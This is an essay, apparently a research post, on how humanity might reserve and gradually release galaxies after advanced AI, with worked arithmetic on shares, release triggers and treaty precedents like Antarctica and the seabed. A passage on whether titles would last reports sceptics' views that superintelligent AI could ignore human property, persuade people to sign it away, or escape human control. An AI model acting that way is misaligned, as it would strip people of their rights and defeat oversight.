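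Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, disagree about whether drift will continue. One would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and thinks it would probably last a few hundred. Another asks what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful, since among billions of religious people somebody would try it, and others would copy them to prove their loyalty. The first commenter expects this to affect only a small share of space. That estimate seems too low, because the practice could spread by imitation even if few people started it. It would end drift for those who adopted it, but also stop them from learning.

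The same commenters discuss coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Some people would not trust a version of themselves that had thought for a thousand years and now wanted things alien to them. One commenter therefore suggests simulating many possible lines of reflection and acting only where they agree, with the later selves trying to help the present one. Nobody knows how to do this yet, but if it worked, it would separate learning from drift, and a reserve's founders could require it before any release.

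If the reserve were divided early, the owners' values would still drift long before their probes reached most galaxies, but less uniformly. Suppose each society has a 30% chance of drifting towards terrible values. If one society decides the fate of the whole reserve, there is a 30% chance that all of it goes badly, whereas if a thousand independent societies own equal parts, about 30% of it almost certainly goes badly. The average is the same, so the choice depends on attitudes to risk. People who see diminishing returns to resources should prefer the thousand owners, while someone who thinks that even a few terrible galaxies would be a catastrophe may prefer a single society, which gives a 70% chance of none. Separate societies also compete, which could favour the ones that care most about expansion.

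### Would an early division last?

A claim to part of the universe protects its holder only if others later honour it. In the 2026 debate over owning galaxies, sceptics argued that property rests on force, and that a superintelligent AI would have no more reason to respect a database of titles than the Spanish had to respect Aztec ownership of gold. Even an AI that formally honoured property could persuade people to sign it away. Several AI systems might also respect one another's claims, as countries do, without respecting those of humans.

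Defenders reply that if AI escapes human control, nobody gets anything, so the question only matters if control succeeds. Companies would then probably have AI systems that follow published rules, including the law, and the people in charge would be rich and want to preserve the existing order. Sceptics answer that a company could train its systems to serve the company, and that an AI which truly cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve an arbitrary distribution of wealth. Titles might therefore well survive if AI was merely obedient, but would be least likely to survive if it was hostile or thoroughly benevolent. An obedient AI is a real possibility, but a weak basis for a division meant to last millions of years.

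People could also undo an equal division by selling their shares. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, or $25,000 for each of 20 billion galaxies. If buyers spent less than 1% of those assets on galaxies, each galaxy would sell for under $250, and an equal share of two and a half galaxies for under $625. Whoever held power a thousand years later might well call the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the owners' probes. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* compares tradable claims on space to the vouchers that Russians received when the state sold off its companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies.

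A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that most people would sell their shares, because there isn't enough money on Earth to offer everyone a tempting price. All the world's wealth would come to only $62,500 a person ($500 trillion ÷ 8 billion). But that is a fortune in many countries, and a person who needs medicine this year may accept far less.

Treaties have a mixed record of lasting. England, France and the Netherlands never accepted the line Spain and Portugal drew, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil went far beyond it until Spain conceded most of that land in 1750. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely two years. He expects an AI agreement between the United States and China to collapse if it has to last fifty years. A reserve that depended on the same kind of treaty would be no more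 durable.

Claims are probably most vulnerable between sale and arrival. A title to a galaxy that nobody has set out for is only a promise by the current authorities. Once an owner's probes have occupied a star system, distance may make the system easier to defend than to attack. An early division is therefore most likely to last if the owners launch immediately, but doing so would give up the option value of waiting.

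### Agreeing on shares before regions

The parties can obtain much of the insurance without assigning any galaxies. They can agree now that each will receive at least a certain share of whatever people eventually release, and leave the choice of regions for later. Suppose that two evenly matched powers guarantee each other a minimum share and the winner of the race takes the rest. With a 10% minimum, the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%, which under the square-root rule is worth 0.63 on average (½ × √0.9 + ½ × √0.1). The pure gamble is worth 0.5 and an even split 0.71, so this small guarantee provides 64% of the possible benefit:

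| Guaranteed minimum for each side | Average value | Part of the insurance benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.55 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.69 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 100% |

A 30% minimum also reduces the part worth fighting over to 40% of the whole. The agreement would have to define the shares carefully, since a power given 30% of the galaxies, all at the outer edge, could complain that it had received almost nothing. The agreement could instead promise 30% of the galaxies at every distance.

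*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* proposes banning the sale of these shares, their use as collateral and very long leases, to keep them from being auctioned off cheaply. The law already treats some things this way, including human organs and most American pension rights. The scenario's supplement suggests only a waiting period before people may sell. A ban would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but it would remove the grievance most likely to make a later government cancel the whole division.

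Principles can also be settled before regions are allocated. Most people could probably agree today to rule out immortal dictators, or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. *AI 2040* prohibits slavery and torture everywhere, and its supplement says that advanced AI may have to work out what those words cover. The nightwatchman essay from Forethought argues that a code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups get around it. A short list of prohibitions, with definitions left open to revision, seems a reasonable compromise, though it would not satisfy everyone. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks religious fundamentalists would waste most of what their galaxies could offer even if they tortured nobody. Another replies that religious wars used to be common, and that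 agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals.

An early agreement could also set something aside for people who take no part in the negotiations. If two evenly matched powers each valued a share of the reachable universe at the square root of its size, each would accept a guaranteed quarter instead of racing for the whole. Up to half could then go to others without leaving either power worse off. If one side's chance of winning rises to 80%, only 32% is available. If both powers valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, nothing would be left over unless the race itself was dangerous. If an evenly matched race carried a 20% chance of mutual ruin, each of these powers would accept 40%, which would leave a fifth for everyone else.

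## How much to divide first and when to release the rest

Two powers could agree that each will get at least 30% of whatever people eventually release and still disagree about how much to release at the start and when to release more. Three published proposals give a figure for the initial release, and the largest figure is about 10^21 times the smallest.

### Three proposals in numbers

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A critic on LessWrong says the team floats dividing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The critic would instead divide only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and let some later competition or civic process assign each further shell of space, also 1,000 light-years thick. This was one of two ideas the critic had after a few minutes' thought, so it has no dates or rules.

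The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed a much smaller share in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019). They would open one eighth of the solar system to development, such as mines and settlements, and leave the rest as wilderness. They planned no later release, so the wilderness is a reserve only in that a later generation could change the rule.

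| First share | Stars | Part of all reachable stars | Equal share for each person alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the solar system | An eighth of the Sun's light | 10^-22 | 3% of the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| The nearest 1,000 light-years | About 10 million | 10^-14 | An 800th of a star |
| 10% of the reachable universe | At least 10^20 | 10% | A quarter of a galaxy |

The table uses the low end of Ord's range, 10^21 reachable stars, and assumes that the one-eighth rule covers sunlight as well as rock. The figure of 10 million stars is a rough estimate. A sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years has a volume of 4.2 billion cubic light-years, and near the Sun there is about one star per 250 cubic light-years. At that density the sphere would hold 17 million stars, but it holds fewer because stars thin out above and below the disc of the Milky Way.

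Even the smallest share in the table is enormous by present standards. If an eighth of the Sun's light were divided among everyone, every 32 people would together have as much energy as the whole Earth now receives. A share of an 800th of a star as bright as the Sun would provide 2.5 million times Earth's sunlight. The proposals differ most in how much they leave for later, since dividing everything within 1,000 light-years would take almost nothing from the reserve, while dividing 10% would take 2 billion galaxies.

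Shells of equal thickness are an awkward unit because they contain very unequal numbers of galaxies. At Ord's average density, a shell 1,000 light-years thick contains less than one galaxy if it lies within about 300 million light-years, while the outermost shell within reach contains about 3,100 (4π × 16,500² × 0.001 × 0.0009, with distances in millions of light-years). The more than 2,000 shells between the Milky Way and Andromeda contain only some scattered small galaxies, and the next hundred or so would cut Andromeda into slices. Releasing whole galaxies, or a set number of stars at a time, would avoid both problems.

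The pace of release matters too, because there are 16.5 million shells and the most distant come last. At one shell a year, people would lose about 0.3% of the reachable galaxies before they could release them. At one a century, the releases would meet the shrinking limit of the reachable universe after 1.5 billion years, 15.07 billion light-years away, and people would lose about 24% of the galaxies (1 − (15.07 ÷ 16.5)³). At one every thousand years, the releases would move outwards only as fast as light does today, and people would lose 81%.

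### Extending the schedule by factors of ten

The critic's account of the *AI 2040* schedule gives no dates after the first millennium. The later dates in this table are extrapolations, not figures from the AI Futures Project, and assume that each wait is ten times as long as the one before. At that rate, ten tranches of 10% would take 10 billion years to release. Each tranche starts with 2 billion galaxies, drawn from all distances.

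| Date of release | Share lost to expansion before release | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Now | None | None |
| 100 to 100,000 years (four tranches) | At most 0.0018% | 40,000 in all |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 360,000 |
| 10 million years | 0.18% | 3.6 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 36 million |
| 1 billion years | 16.6% | 330 million |
| 10 billion years | 83% | 1.7 billion |

The whole schedule would lose about 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of the total, and the last two tranches account for 98% of that.

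People could avoid this loss by releasing the most distant galaxies first. The final tranche would then be the nearest 10%, which lie within 7.7 billion light-years (16.5 × ∛0.1). Light sent 10 billion years from now could still reach galaxies that are 9.1 billion light-years away today, so the whole tranche would still be reachable. But the first owners would get the outermost tenth of the reachable universe, and light would take almost 60 billion years to reach even the nearest part of it. Few people would accept that as their whole share, so a workable version would add some nearby stars to each early tranche.

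Political risk would ruin this schedule long before expansion did. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a year, the tranche due in a century would have a 90% chance of surviving until release, the one due in a millennium 37%, and the one due in 10,000 years one in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). On average, people would hand out only 23% of the reachable universe (10% × (1 + 0.905 + 0.368)). The 100-million-year tranche would have a better than even chance of surviving only if the annual risk were below one in 144 million.

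The later waits also add little learning. If each century brings half of the remaining improvement, 99.9% of it comes within a millennium. Later tranches would still give something to people born later, but they would barely improve the decision.

### The one-eighth rule as a warning

Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because an economy that has used an eighth of its resources needs only three more doublings to use everything. People tend to notice exponential growth late, so the rule stops them while they still have time to change course. The limit still leaves a lot to use, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the iron ore on Earth.

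They calculate that at 3.5% growth a year, industry would reach the limit in about 400 years and would then have 60 years left. The 400 years contain nearly 20 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 950,000 (1.035^400). The remaining 60 years contain three doublings of 20 years each.

Growth driven by AI could be much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, and in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, even the slowdown he recommends has the economy roughly doubling every year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, reports that American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 and that treaties limit robots and computing power to quadrupling each year. The reviewer finds these growth forecasts high and expects 30% to 60%. The same 20 doublings and the three that follow would take:

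| Growth | Time to reach one eighth | Time left after that |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 400 years | 60 years |
| 30% a year | 52 years | 8 years |
| 80% a year | 23 years | 3.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 20 years | 3 years |
| Quadrupling every year | 10 years | 18 months |

An economy that doubles every year would go from using an eighth of the available resources to using all of them in three years, which is less time than the members of Intelsat needed to negotiate their permanent agreements. Stopping at an eighth would therefore give too little warning. To get 60 years' notice at that speed, people would have to stop at about one part in 10^18 (1/2^60). They would reach that point before there was any significant space industry, so the rules would have to be ready in advance. Elvis and Milligan also want an early agreement, because nobody yet has a stake in breaking it.

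Using the icy bodies beyond Neptune, in the Kuiper Belt and the Oort cloud, would not make the supply of material last much longer. Even a supply a thousand times larger allows only ten more doublings, which take 200 years at 3.5% growth or ten years if industry doubles annually.

The one-eighth rule works much better between the stars, where the speed of travel limits growth. Probes that spread at a constant speed fill a volume that grows as the cube of time, so they have filled an eighth of a sphere when they are halfway to its edge (½³ = ⅛). If the first allocation is the nearest 1,000 light-years, probes at nearly the speed of light would fill an eighth of it after 500 years, which leaves 500 years' warning before they reach the edge. At a tenth of the speed of light, the warning would be 5,000 years. However fast an economy grew at home, the warning could not be shorter than 500 years.

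The rule also needs a unit of measurement. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* describes a trade-off that Elvis and Milligan would allow: if settlers needed more than an eighth of the surface of Mars, people might protect more of the asteroid belt in exchange. This exchange is impossible by mass, because an eighth of Mars weighs about 8 × 10^22 kilograms, more than 30 times as much as the whole belt, which weighs 2.4 × 10^21. The result would be different if the unit were surface area or usable iron. Milligan calls the principle "a conversation shaper", which seems a fair description while the unit is undecided. *Mars Environmental Protection* describes the principle as easy to turn into policy for a single planet, where land area is a natural measure.

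### What the first share has to achieve

The first share must be large enough to satisfy those who could otherwise take more. The size required depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to them. In the example of two evenly matched powers for whom the value of resources grows with their square root, each demands a quarter of the reachable universe, which is far more than a first allocation of 1,000 light-years would provide.

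But suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. An even chance of a large amount or a small one is then worth as much as the square root of the two multiplied together. If the winner of a race would get all the starlight within reach, 4 × 10^46 watts, and the loser would keep as much energy as Earth now gets from the Sun, 2 × 10^17 watts, each power would accept a guaranteed

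√(4 × 10^46 × 2 × 10^17) ≈ 9 × 10^31 watts

That is the output of about 220,000 Suns. The 10 million nearest stars could supply it to both powers even if they averaged only a tenth of the Sun's brightness, but the solar system alone could not. So the shell proposal gives away enough to prevent a race between powers of this kind, but far too little to prevent one between powers that follow the square-root rule.

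A guaranteed minimum share of the later tranches could make up the difference, so the powers should negotiate it together with the first allocation.

Ordinary people may be easier to satisfy. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the scenario, governments pay out the gains from AI as a citizen's dividend, which reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035. People with that income may not care much about a quarter of a galaxy, though those who hope to live for billions of years or have a religious or moral plan for it might.

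The first share must also provide the resources for research and for protecting the reserve. Even the solar system is ample for this. Armstrong and Sandberg describe launches to every reachable galaxy that would take six hours with all of the Sun's light. With only an eighth of it, they would take two days. The first share would have to include collectors for that energy, and nobody knows how much defending a reserve against a determined attacker would require.

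Research needs a first allocation that extends a little beyond the Solar System. People can test self-replicating probes on asteroids, but they can't learn near the Sun how probes behave when instructions take years to arrive. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a century to reach a star 10 light-years away, and its first report would take another ten years to return. If the first allocation included a few nearby stars, the earliest results would arrive about ten years after the second tranche in the *AI 2040* schedule, which is a good reason to delay that tranche by a few decades.

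### One owner could dominate the solar system

Third, the first share has to avoid giving one party control over everyone else. Even a small share could give a party that control, because MacAskill's billionfold gain in energy is available in the solar system alone. A company that held 1% of the Sun's output would have about 10 million times as much energy as Earth receives. The one-eighth rule would not prevent such control if one company owned the whole eighth.

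The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* explains how a small lead could grow into control of the solar system. A builder mines asteroids, turns the material into solar collectors, and uses their power to mine more. Eventually the collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud that captures most of the Sun's light. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for such a swarm, builders gather 1% of the material in the first 27 years and the other 99% in the next four.

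The post estimates that a rival who started four years after the first builder would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion compared with $500 million. After five years, it would be 150 times as much. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The post gives a 20% chance that someone could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, since collectors a few millimetres thick are almost invisible from Earth edge-on.

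These figures are uncertain. The author expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. One commenter thinks it could be far quicker, because industry that doubled every month could grow from a billion kilograms to the mass of Mercury in about four years (47 doublings). Another considers a secret project absurd, because most of the technology doesn't exist and developing it would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme. A third suspects that the fastest-growing economy would dominate before it left Earth, in which case rules about space would come too late to matter.

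If the contest reaches space, fixed shares could turn a lasting lead into a temporary one. Suppose two parties each get half the solar system and double their industry every year, but one starts a year earlier. The leader is twice as large until it has filled its half, and the other catches up a year later. Without fixed shares, the leader would keep expanding and take most of the other half too.

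The danger is that the leader could outgrow its rival during that year. If industry doubled every month, the leader would become 4,096 times (2^12) as large as its rival and could destroy it. Under the scenario's limit of quadrupling each year, a one-year lead would make it at most four times as large. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this limit to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on existing numbers. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

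*What to do in a vulnerable universe* considers a permanent limit on how much anyone may own, which could be one star system or a million. Only an enforcer would have legal access to enough resources to defeat an owner who broke the limit. The enforcer could then punish violations easily, but it would also hold the dominant position that the limit was meant to prevent. The post recognises this as a hard problem.

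The effect of the first allocation also depends on whether anyone respects it. If property rights do not survive superintelligence, assigning equal shares will not stop anyone from taking more, and only limits that rivals can check and enforce on each other will help.

### Releasing on a date

A date is the simplest trigger for a release. Nobody can bring it forward by cheating, and it is obvious when it has arrived. But it has to be set without knowing how quickly the questions that justified waiting will be answered. A century might pass without any progress on them, or AI might answer them all in five years.

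A release set by date can also come long after growth has reached the limits of the first allocation. Suppose the first allocation is the solar system and industry starts by using as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. If its energy use doubled every year, it would use all the Sun's light after 31 years (2^31 ≈ 2 billion). If the next release were set for year 100, the owners would then wait 69 years with immense industrial power and nothing left to expand into.

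People can't manipulate the release date, but they can prepare for it. Impatient people have little reason to fight over a release a century away, but they have more reason as the date approaches. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a galaxy due in ten years is worth 74% of one today (1.03^−10). The competition for position would therefore return before every release, or nine times in a schedule of ten tranches. Smaller tranches would reduce the amount at stake each time.

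### Releasing by vote

Releasing the rest by vote instead of on a fixed date means the decision can take account of what people have learned. The obvious way to manipulate the vote is to create more voters. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital and warns that, if they had equal political rights, they would soon hold nearly all the votes.

Readers of the LessWrong shell proposal raised this problem, and its author suggested treating all copies of a mind as one claimant. Copiers could respond by making each copy slightly different. A stricter rule would have all the descendants of a mind share its original vote, however much they had changed. That would stop the copying, but applied to people, it would give an only child five times the vote of someone with four siblings. Fixing the list of voters at the start would be hard to cheat, but it would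 exclude the later generations the reserve is meant for.

Voters can also change their minds for bad reasons. Owners of the first allocation could spend vast sums on persuasion, or take over the body that counts the votes. In the discussion of *on owning galaxies*, one participant says that Stalin took control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions, and argues that the head of a leading AI company may already be able to do the same within the company.

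A high threshold makes a corrupt release less likely but gives a minority the power to block an honest one. If release needs 80% of the votes, any group with just over 20% can prevent it. Blocking is the less serious abuse for a century or two, because people can hold another vote and the expansion of the universe puts very few galaxies out of reach in the meantime. A corrupt release is harder to undo, because nobody can easily take back a tranche after its new owners have launched their probes.

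### Releasing when people know enough

The most direct approach would be to release a tranche once people learn what they were waiting to find out. This could work well for questions of physics. For example, people could agree to release a tranche once astronomers establish, at the usual 5σ standard, whether dark energy is changing. Competing teams could check the result, so a false one would be hard to sustain for long.

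The nightwatchman essay, also from Forethought, suggests it may be best to delay expansion until technology is close to its limits, because only then will people know what dangers the rules must cover. Whether technology has reached that point is much harder to check. For example, physicists in the 1890s could have declared their subject nearly complete, a few years before relativity and quantum theory.

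Moral knowledge has no agreed test. In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten introduces, superintelligent systems solve whichever philosophical problems they can, soon after 2040. If people trusted the answers, this condition could be met decades before the second tranche is due. A reply from the scenario's team, in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, agrees that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and won't happen by default.

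Whoever trained the AI judges could make sure that they reached a convenient verdict. To guard against this, people could require rival countries to train separate judges, and release nothing until all the judges agreed. If three judges each had a 10% chance of approving a bad release, and their errors were independent, all three would approve one bad release in a thousand. But systems that learn from the same books and websites tend to make the same mistakes, so the protection would be weaker than that. Opponents of a release could also obstruct the research to keep the question open.

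### Releasing when the first share is in use

People could also release the rest once owners had used a certain share of what they already had. This seems sensible, because there is little reason to release new galaxies while the old ones are still empty. It also adjusts to the pace of growth, unlike a fixed date. MacAskill's 1% threshold for the space economy relies on the same kind of measurement, though he would use it to begin restrictions rather than end them.

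A release condition based on measured use is the easiest to game. An owner who wanted more galaxies could surround every star with easy-to-build collectors and throw the energy away. The owner would then gain galaxies through the waste that a reserve is supposed to prevent. Counting only useful work would require someone to decide what work is useful. An owner who wanted no further release could leave a large share idle.

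The choice of threshold also matters less when growth is fast. Industry that doubles every year goes from using 1% of its allocation to using an eighth in about 3.6 years (log₂ 12.5). The interval would be far longer between the stars. Probes spreading from the center of a sphere have filled 1% of it when they are about 22% of the way to its edge, and an eighth when they are halfway. In an allocation with a radius of 1,000 light-years, going from 1% to an eighth would take roughly 285 years at nearly the speed of light. A trigger based on use is therefore more practical for later tranches than for the solar system.

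### Winners of the first round

Under any of these triggers, people who did well in the first round will have an advantage in the next. If the holder auctions each tranche and everyone's wealth has grown at the same rate, someone who owned 1% of the first tranche can afford 1% of every later one. Ten auctions would then produce the same division as a single auction today.

Small differences in growth make this much worse. If one owner's wealth grows by 1% a year more than everyone else's, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows 2.7-fold in a century (1.01^100) and about 21,000-fold in a millennium. If that owner started with 1% of all wealth, they could outbid everyone else combined by more than 200 to 1 when the third *AI 2040* tranche came up for sale.

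Equal shares for everyone alive at each release would remove the advantage of wealth but again reward people for copying themselves. The holder could instead bar anyone who already had more than a set amount. Rich owners would then split their holdings among relatives, companies and loyal copies, much as people do today to avoid taxes. People could also game a reward for good behaviour. The scenario's epilogue sets aside 10% of resources for people who acted altruistically, and the LessWrong critic expects people to learn how to look altruistic.

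Rules against buying up shares and rules against copying minds to claim more of them work better together. Each tranche could be divided equally among claimants who were not descended from any mind that had already received a share, and they could not sell their shares for a long period. People would still cheat, but a billion new copies would bring their maker nothing, and nobody could immediately use a fortune from the first round to buy up the second. However, later members of old families would get nothing from new releases and would depend on what their ancestors kept for them.

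### Combining the conditions

A release could require several conditions at once, such as a minimum date, a scientific finding and a vote. If a group trying to force a bad release has a 20% chance of dishonestly meeting each of two conditions, and those chances are independent, it has only a 4% chance of meeting both. But requiring both also makes delay more likely. If an honest release has an 80% chance of meeting each condition on time, again independently, it has only a 64% chance of meeting both on time. The added protection is worth the delay while the reserve is safe, but not if every further century brings a 10% chance of losing it.

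Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has proposed a way for people with opposite expectations to agree on conditions. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his suggestion that both sides list events in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to slowing AI development if enough of them happen within a set time. People who expect disaster would sign because they think the events will occur, and optimists would sign because they think they won't.

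The same method could let people agree on when to release a reserve without first settling their disagreements about AI. They could agree to release it early if independent judges confirm that AI has answered the great moral questions by 2060. People who expect AI to succeed could accept this rule because they expect an early release, and people who doubt it could accept because they expect the reserve to stay closed.

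The review supports the idea in theory but raises the questions of who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect others to honour it. People have often rushed past events they once regarded as obvious red lines. The temptation to ignore a reserve's conditions would be strongest for the owners of the first allocation. By the time a condition failed and the reserve's holder told them to wait, they could have millions of times more energy than Earth has now.

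## Institutions that could hold the reserve

An institution holding the reserve needs rules that the owners of the solar system accept, or some power to stop them from claiming it early. No such institution exists for galaxies, but countries have spent decades managing Antarctica, where ownership is not agreed, a seabed that belongs to everyone, and territories moving toward self-government. A reserve could borrow rules from these arrangements, and their records give some idea of which rules work.

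### What a holder has to do

A holder must be able to refuse claims. If a company claims the Virgo cluster, the holder has to reject the claim, and courts and governments have to accept that decision. Its records of what it has released, to whom and on what terms have to remain readable and trusted for a thousand years. It has to represent absent claimants, such as people not yet born, because present claimants will argue for themselves. It has to release portions of the reserve on schedule, even though each release leaves it with less to govern. It also has to survive its founders, who may change their minds, lose power or cease to exist.

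Few institutions could do all of this well. A body that requires unanimity is good at refusing claims but bad at releasing tranches. Simple majority control makes releases easy, including ones that shouldn't happen.

### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The United States and Russia still maintain what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim", meaning they have made no claim but could.

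*The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), which twelve countries signed in 1959, leaves territorial disputes in Antarctica unresolved. Under Article IV, countries keep their existing claims but don't have to recognise each other's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building research stations therefore brings a country no closer to owning the land.

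An article like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which freezes territorial claims, could help with a reserve whose galaxies are open to use but not to ownership. People could send probes to the Virgo cluster without gaining any right to it, so they would have less reason to hurry there. Powers that disagree about who deserves the cluster could all sign, because none of them would have to concede anything. But freezing a claim doesn't remove it, and if the Antarctic Treaty collapsed, seven countries would still have their old claims. A reserve would be safer if people agreed to the article before anyone had made a claim.

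The twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty have a permanent vote. A country that joins later can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Measures take effect when every voting country has approved them. Any voting country may send inspectors to any station at any time. The research requirement keeps out countries that have no stake in the continent, but it would be a poor rule for a reserve because it would give votes to whoever could launch probes, and they are the most likely to want an early release.

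The ban on mining came later. In June 1988, the treaty countries adopted a convention that would have permitted mining under supervision. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May 1989 that Australia would not sign it, and France joined Australia that August. By October 1991, 40 months after adopting the convention, the countries had adopted a ban instead. This reversal was probably possible because no company had a mine in Antarctica yet.

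The ban is in Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually known as the Madrid Protocol, which came into force on 14 January 1998. People often describe it as a 50-year ban, but it has no end date. Until 2048, lifting it takes the agreement of every voting country. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, which could lift the ban in three steps:

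1. A majority of the parties adopts the change. The majority has to include three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, which means 20 of them.
2. The change has to come with a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
3. Three-quarters of the current voting countries ratify it, including all of the original 26.

The last step lets any one of the 26 block a change to the ban, but the protocol also has an exit clause. If a change has not come into force three years after its adoption, any country may give notice that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. If a conference adopted a change at the first opportunity, in January 2048, countries could give notice from January 2051, and the first could be out by January 2053. One country that refused to ratify would therefore stop the new mining rules, but could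 not stop others from leaving and mining without any rules. To prevent such exits, seven of the 26 would have to oppose the change, which is enough to keep the conference from adopting it.

A three-quarters rule is still a good compromise between refusing and releasing. Suppose each of 26 countries independently has a 90% chance of approving a good release and a 50% chance of approving a bad one. If all of them had to agree, 6% of good releases would pass (0.9^26). If 20 had to agree, 99% of the good ones would pass and only 0.5% of the bad ones. Real countries follow their allies, so more bad releases would pass than in this example.

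The Antarctic Treaty has lasted 65 years without a new claim or a commercial mine. That record is impressive, but it has been easy to keep because ice covers nearly all of the continent and minerals are cheaper to mine elsewhere. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) says that China's main economic interest in the region is marine life, and that China may turn to minerals after 2048.

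Consensus has a worse record where use had already begun. The commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean also needs consensus, and Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the commission has gone ten years in a row without agreeing on a new protected area. Requiring consensus preserves the existing rule. It has kept mines out of Antarctica, where mining is banned, and kept protected areas from spreading at sea, where fishing is mostly allowed. A reserve that depends on consensus therefore needs to be closed to use from the start.

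Secrecy is another weakness. The treaty countries negotiate behind closed doors, a practice outsiders call the "Ice Curtain". After pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, they published the minutes of their 2026 Hiroshima meeting within a month (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*). An institution that held the reserve and met in secret could hardly claim to represent absent people, because nobody outside the room could object on their behalf.

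### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement, which the United Nations adopted in 1979, declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 11 rules out ownership of the surface, the subsurface and any resources "in place". In *Beyond UNISPACE*, O'Brien takes "in place" to mean that a miner may own what it has dug out.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement leaves the rules for mining until later. The parties promise to set up an international regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The regime is supposed to develop resources safely, manage them rationally, expand opportunities to use them and share the benefits equitably. The agreement does not specify who would run the regime, how it would vote or who decides that mining is about to become feasible.

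Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. According to O'Brien, critics, mostly in rich countries and private industry, feared that they would have to share their profits, hand over their technology, pay fees to a bloated agency and compete with a mining company run by governments. Countries were being asked to join before the regime existed and its terms were known, so nobody could show the critics that these fears were wrong.

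Poorer countries have the opposite worry. In *Owning Outer Space*, Reinstein (1999) warns that a first-come rule could let the early spacefaring nations claim the most accessible resources before others arrive, extending today's inequality into space.

O'Brien thinks a supplementary agreement could rescue the treaty. It would rule out a government mining company, have companies sell technology at a fair price, and give miners exclusive rights to a limited area for a limited time. Fees would cover only the agency's costs at first, and the members would decide later whether to share any further revenue. He admits that this postpones deciding how to share the benefits, the question that originally divided countries.

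Timing is a more serious problem for a reserve. Countries took nine years, from 1973 to 1982, to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it came into force 12 years later. If space industry doubled every year, it would grow 512-fold in nine years. Negotiators who began when mining was about to become feasible could finish after one country had already won and had little reason to share.

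The Moon Agreement also covers only the solar system, the part of space that most proposals would divide first. Even if every country joined, it would place no restrictions on the rest of the universe.

### How the Seabed Authority sets areas aside

The International Seabed Authority governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, which is also the common heritage of mankind. It is the closest existing model for a managed reserve because it sets an area aside whenever it gives one out. The main target is polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore that lie loose on the seabed. As the International Seabed Authority (2024) explains, the procedure works like this:

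1. A company or agency with a government sponsor applies to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, large enough for two mines.
2. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data for both.
3. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, checks the estimates and recommends which part the applicant should get.
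4. The Council, a body of 36 countries, decides on the application.
5. Once the applicant has a contract for one part, the other goes into a "site bank" of reserved areas.
6. The Authority's own planned mining company, the Enterprise, has the first choice of the banked areas. If it doesn't want one, a developing country or a company that it sponsors can apply.

Someone who wanted one galaxy would have to survey two and leave the other to the reserve. The reserve would then contain galaxies at every distance, not just the remote ones that nobody wants yet, and the institution holding it would not have to pay for the surveys.

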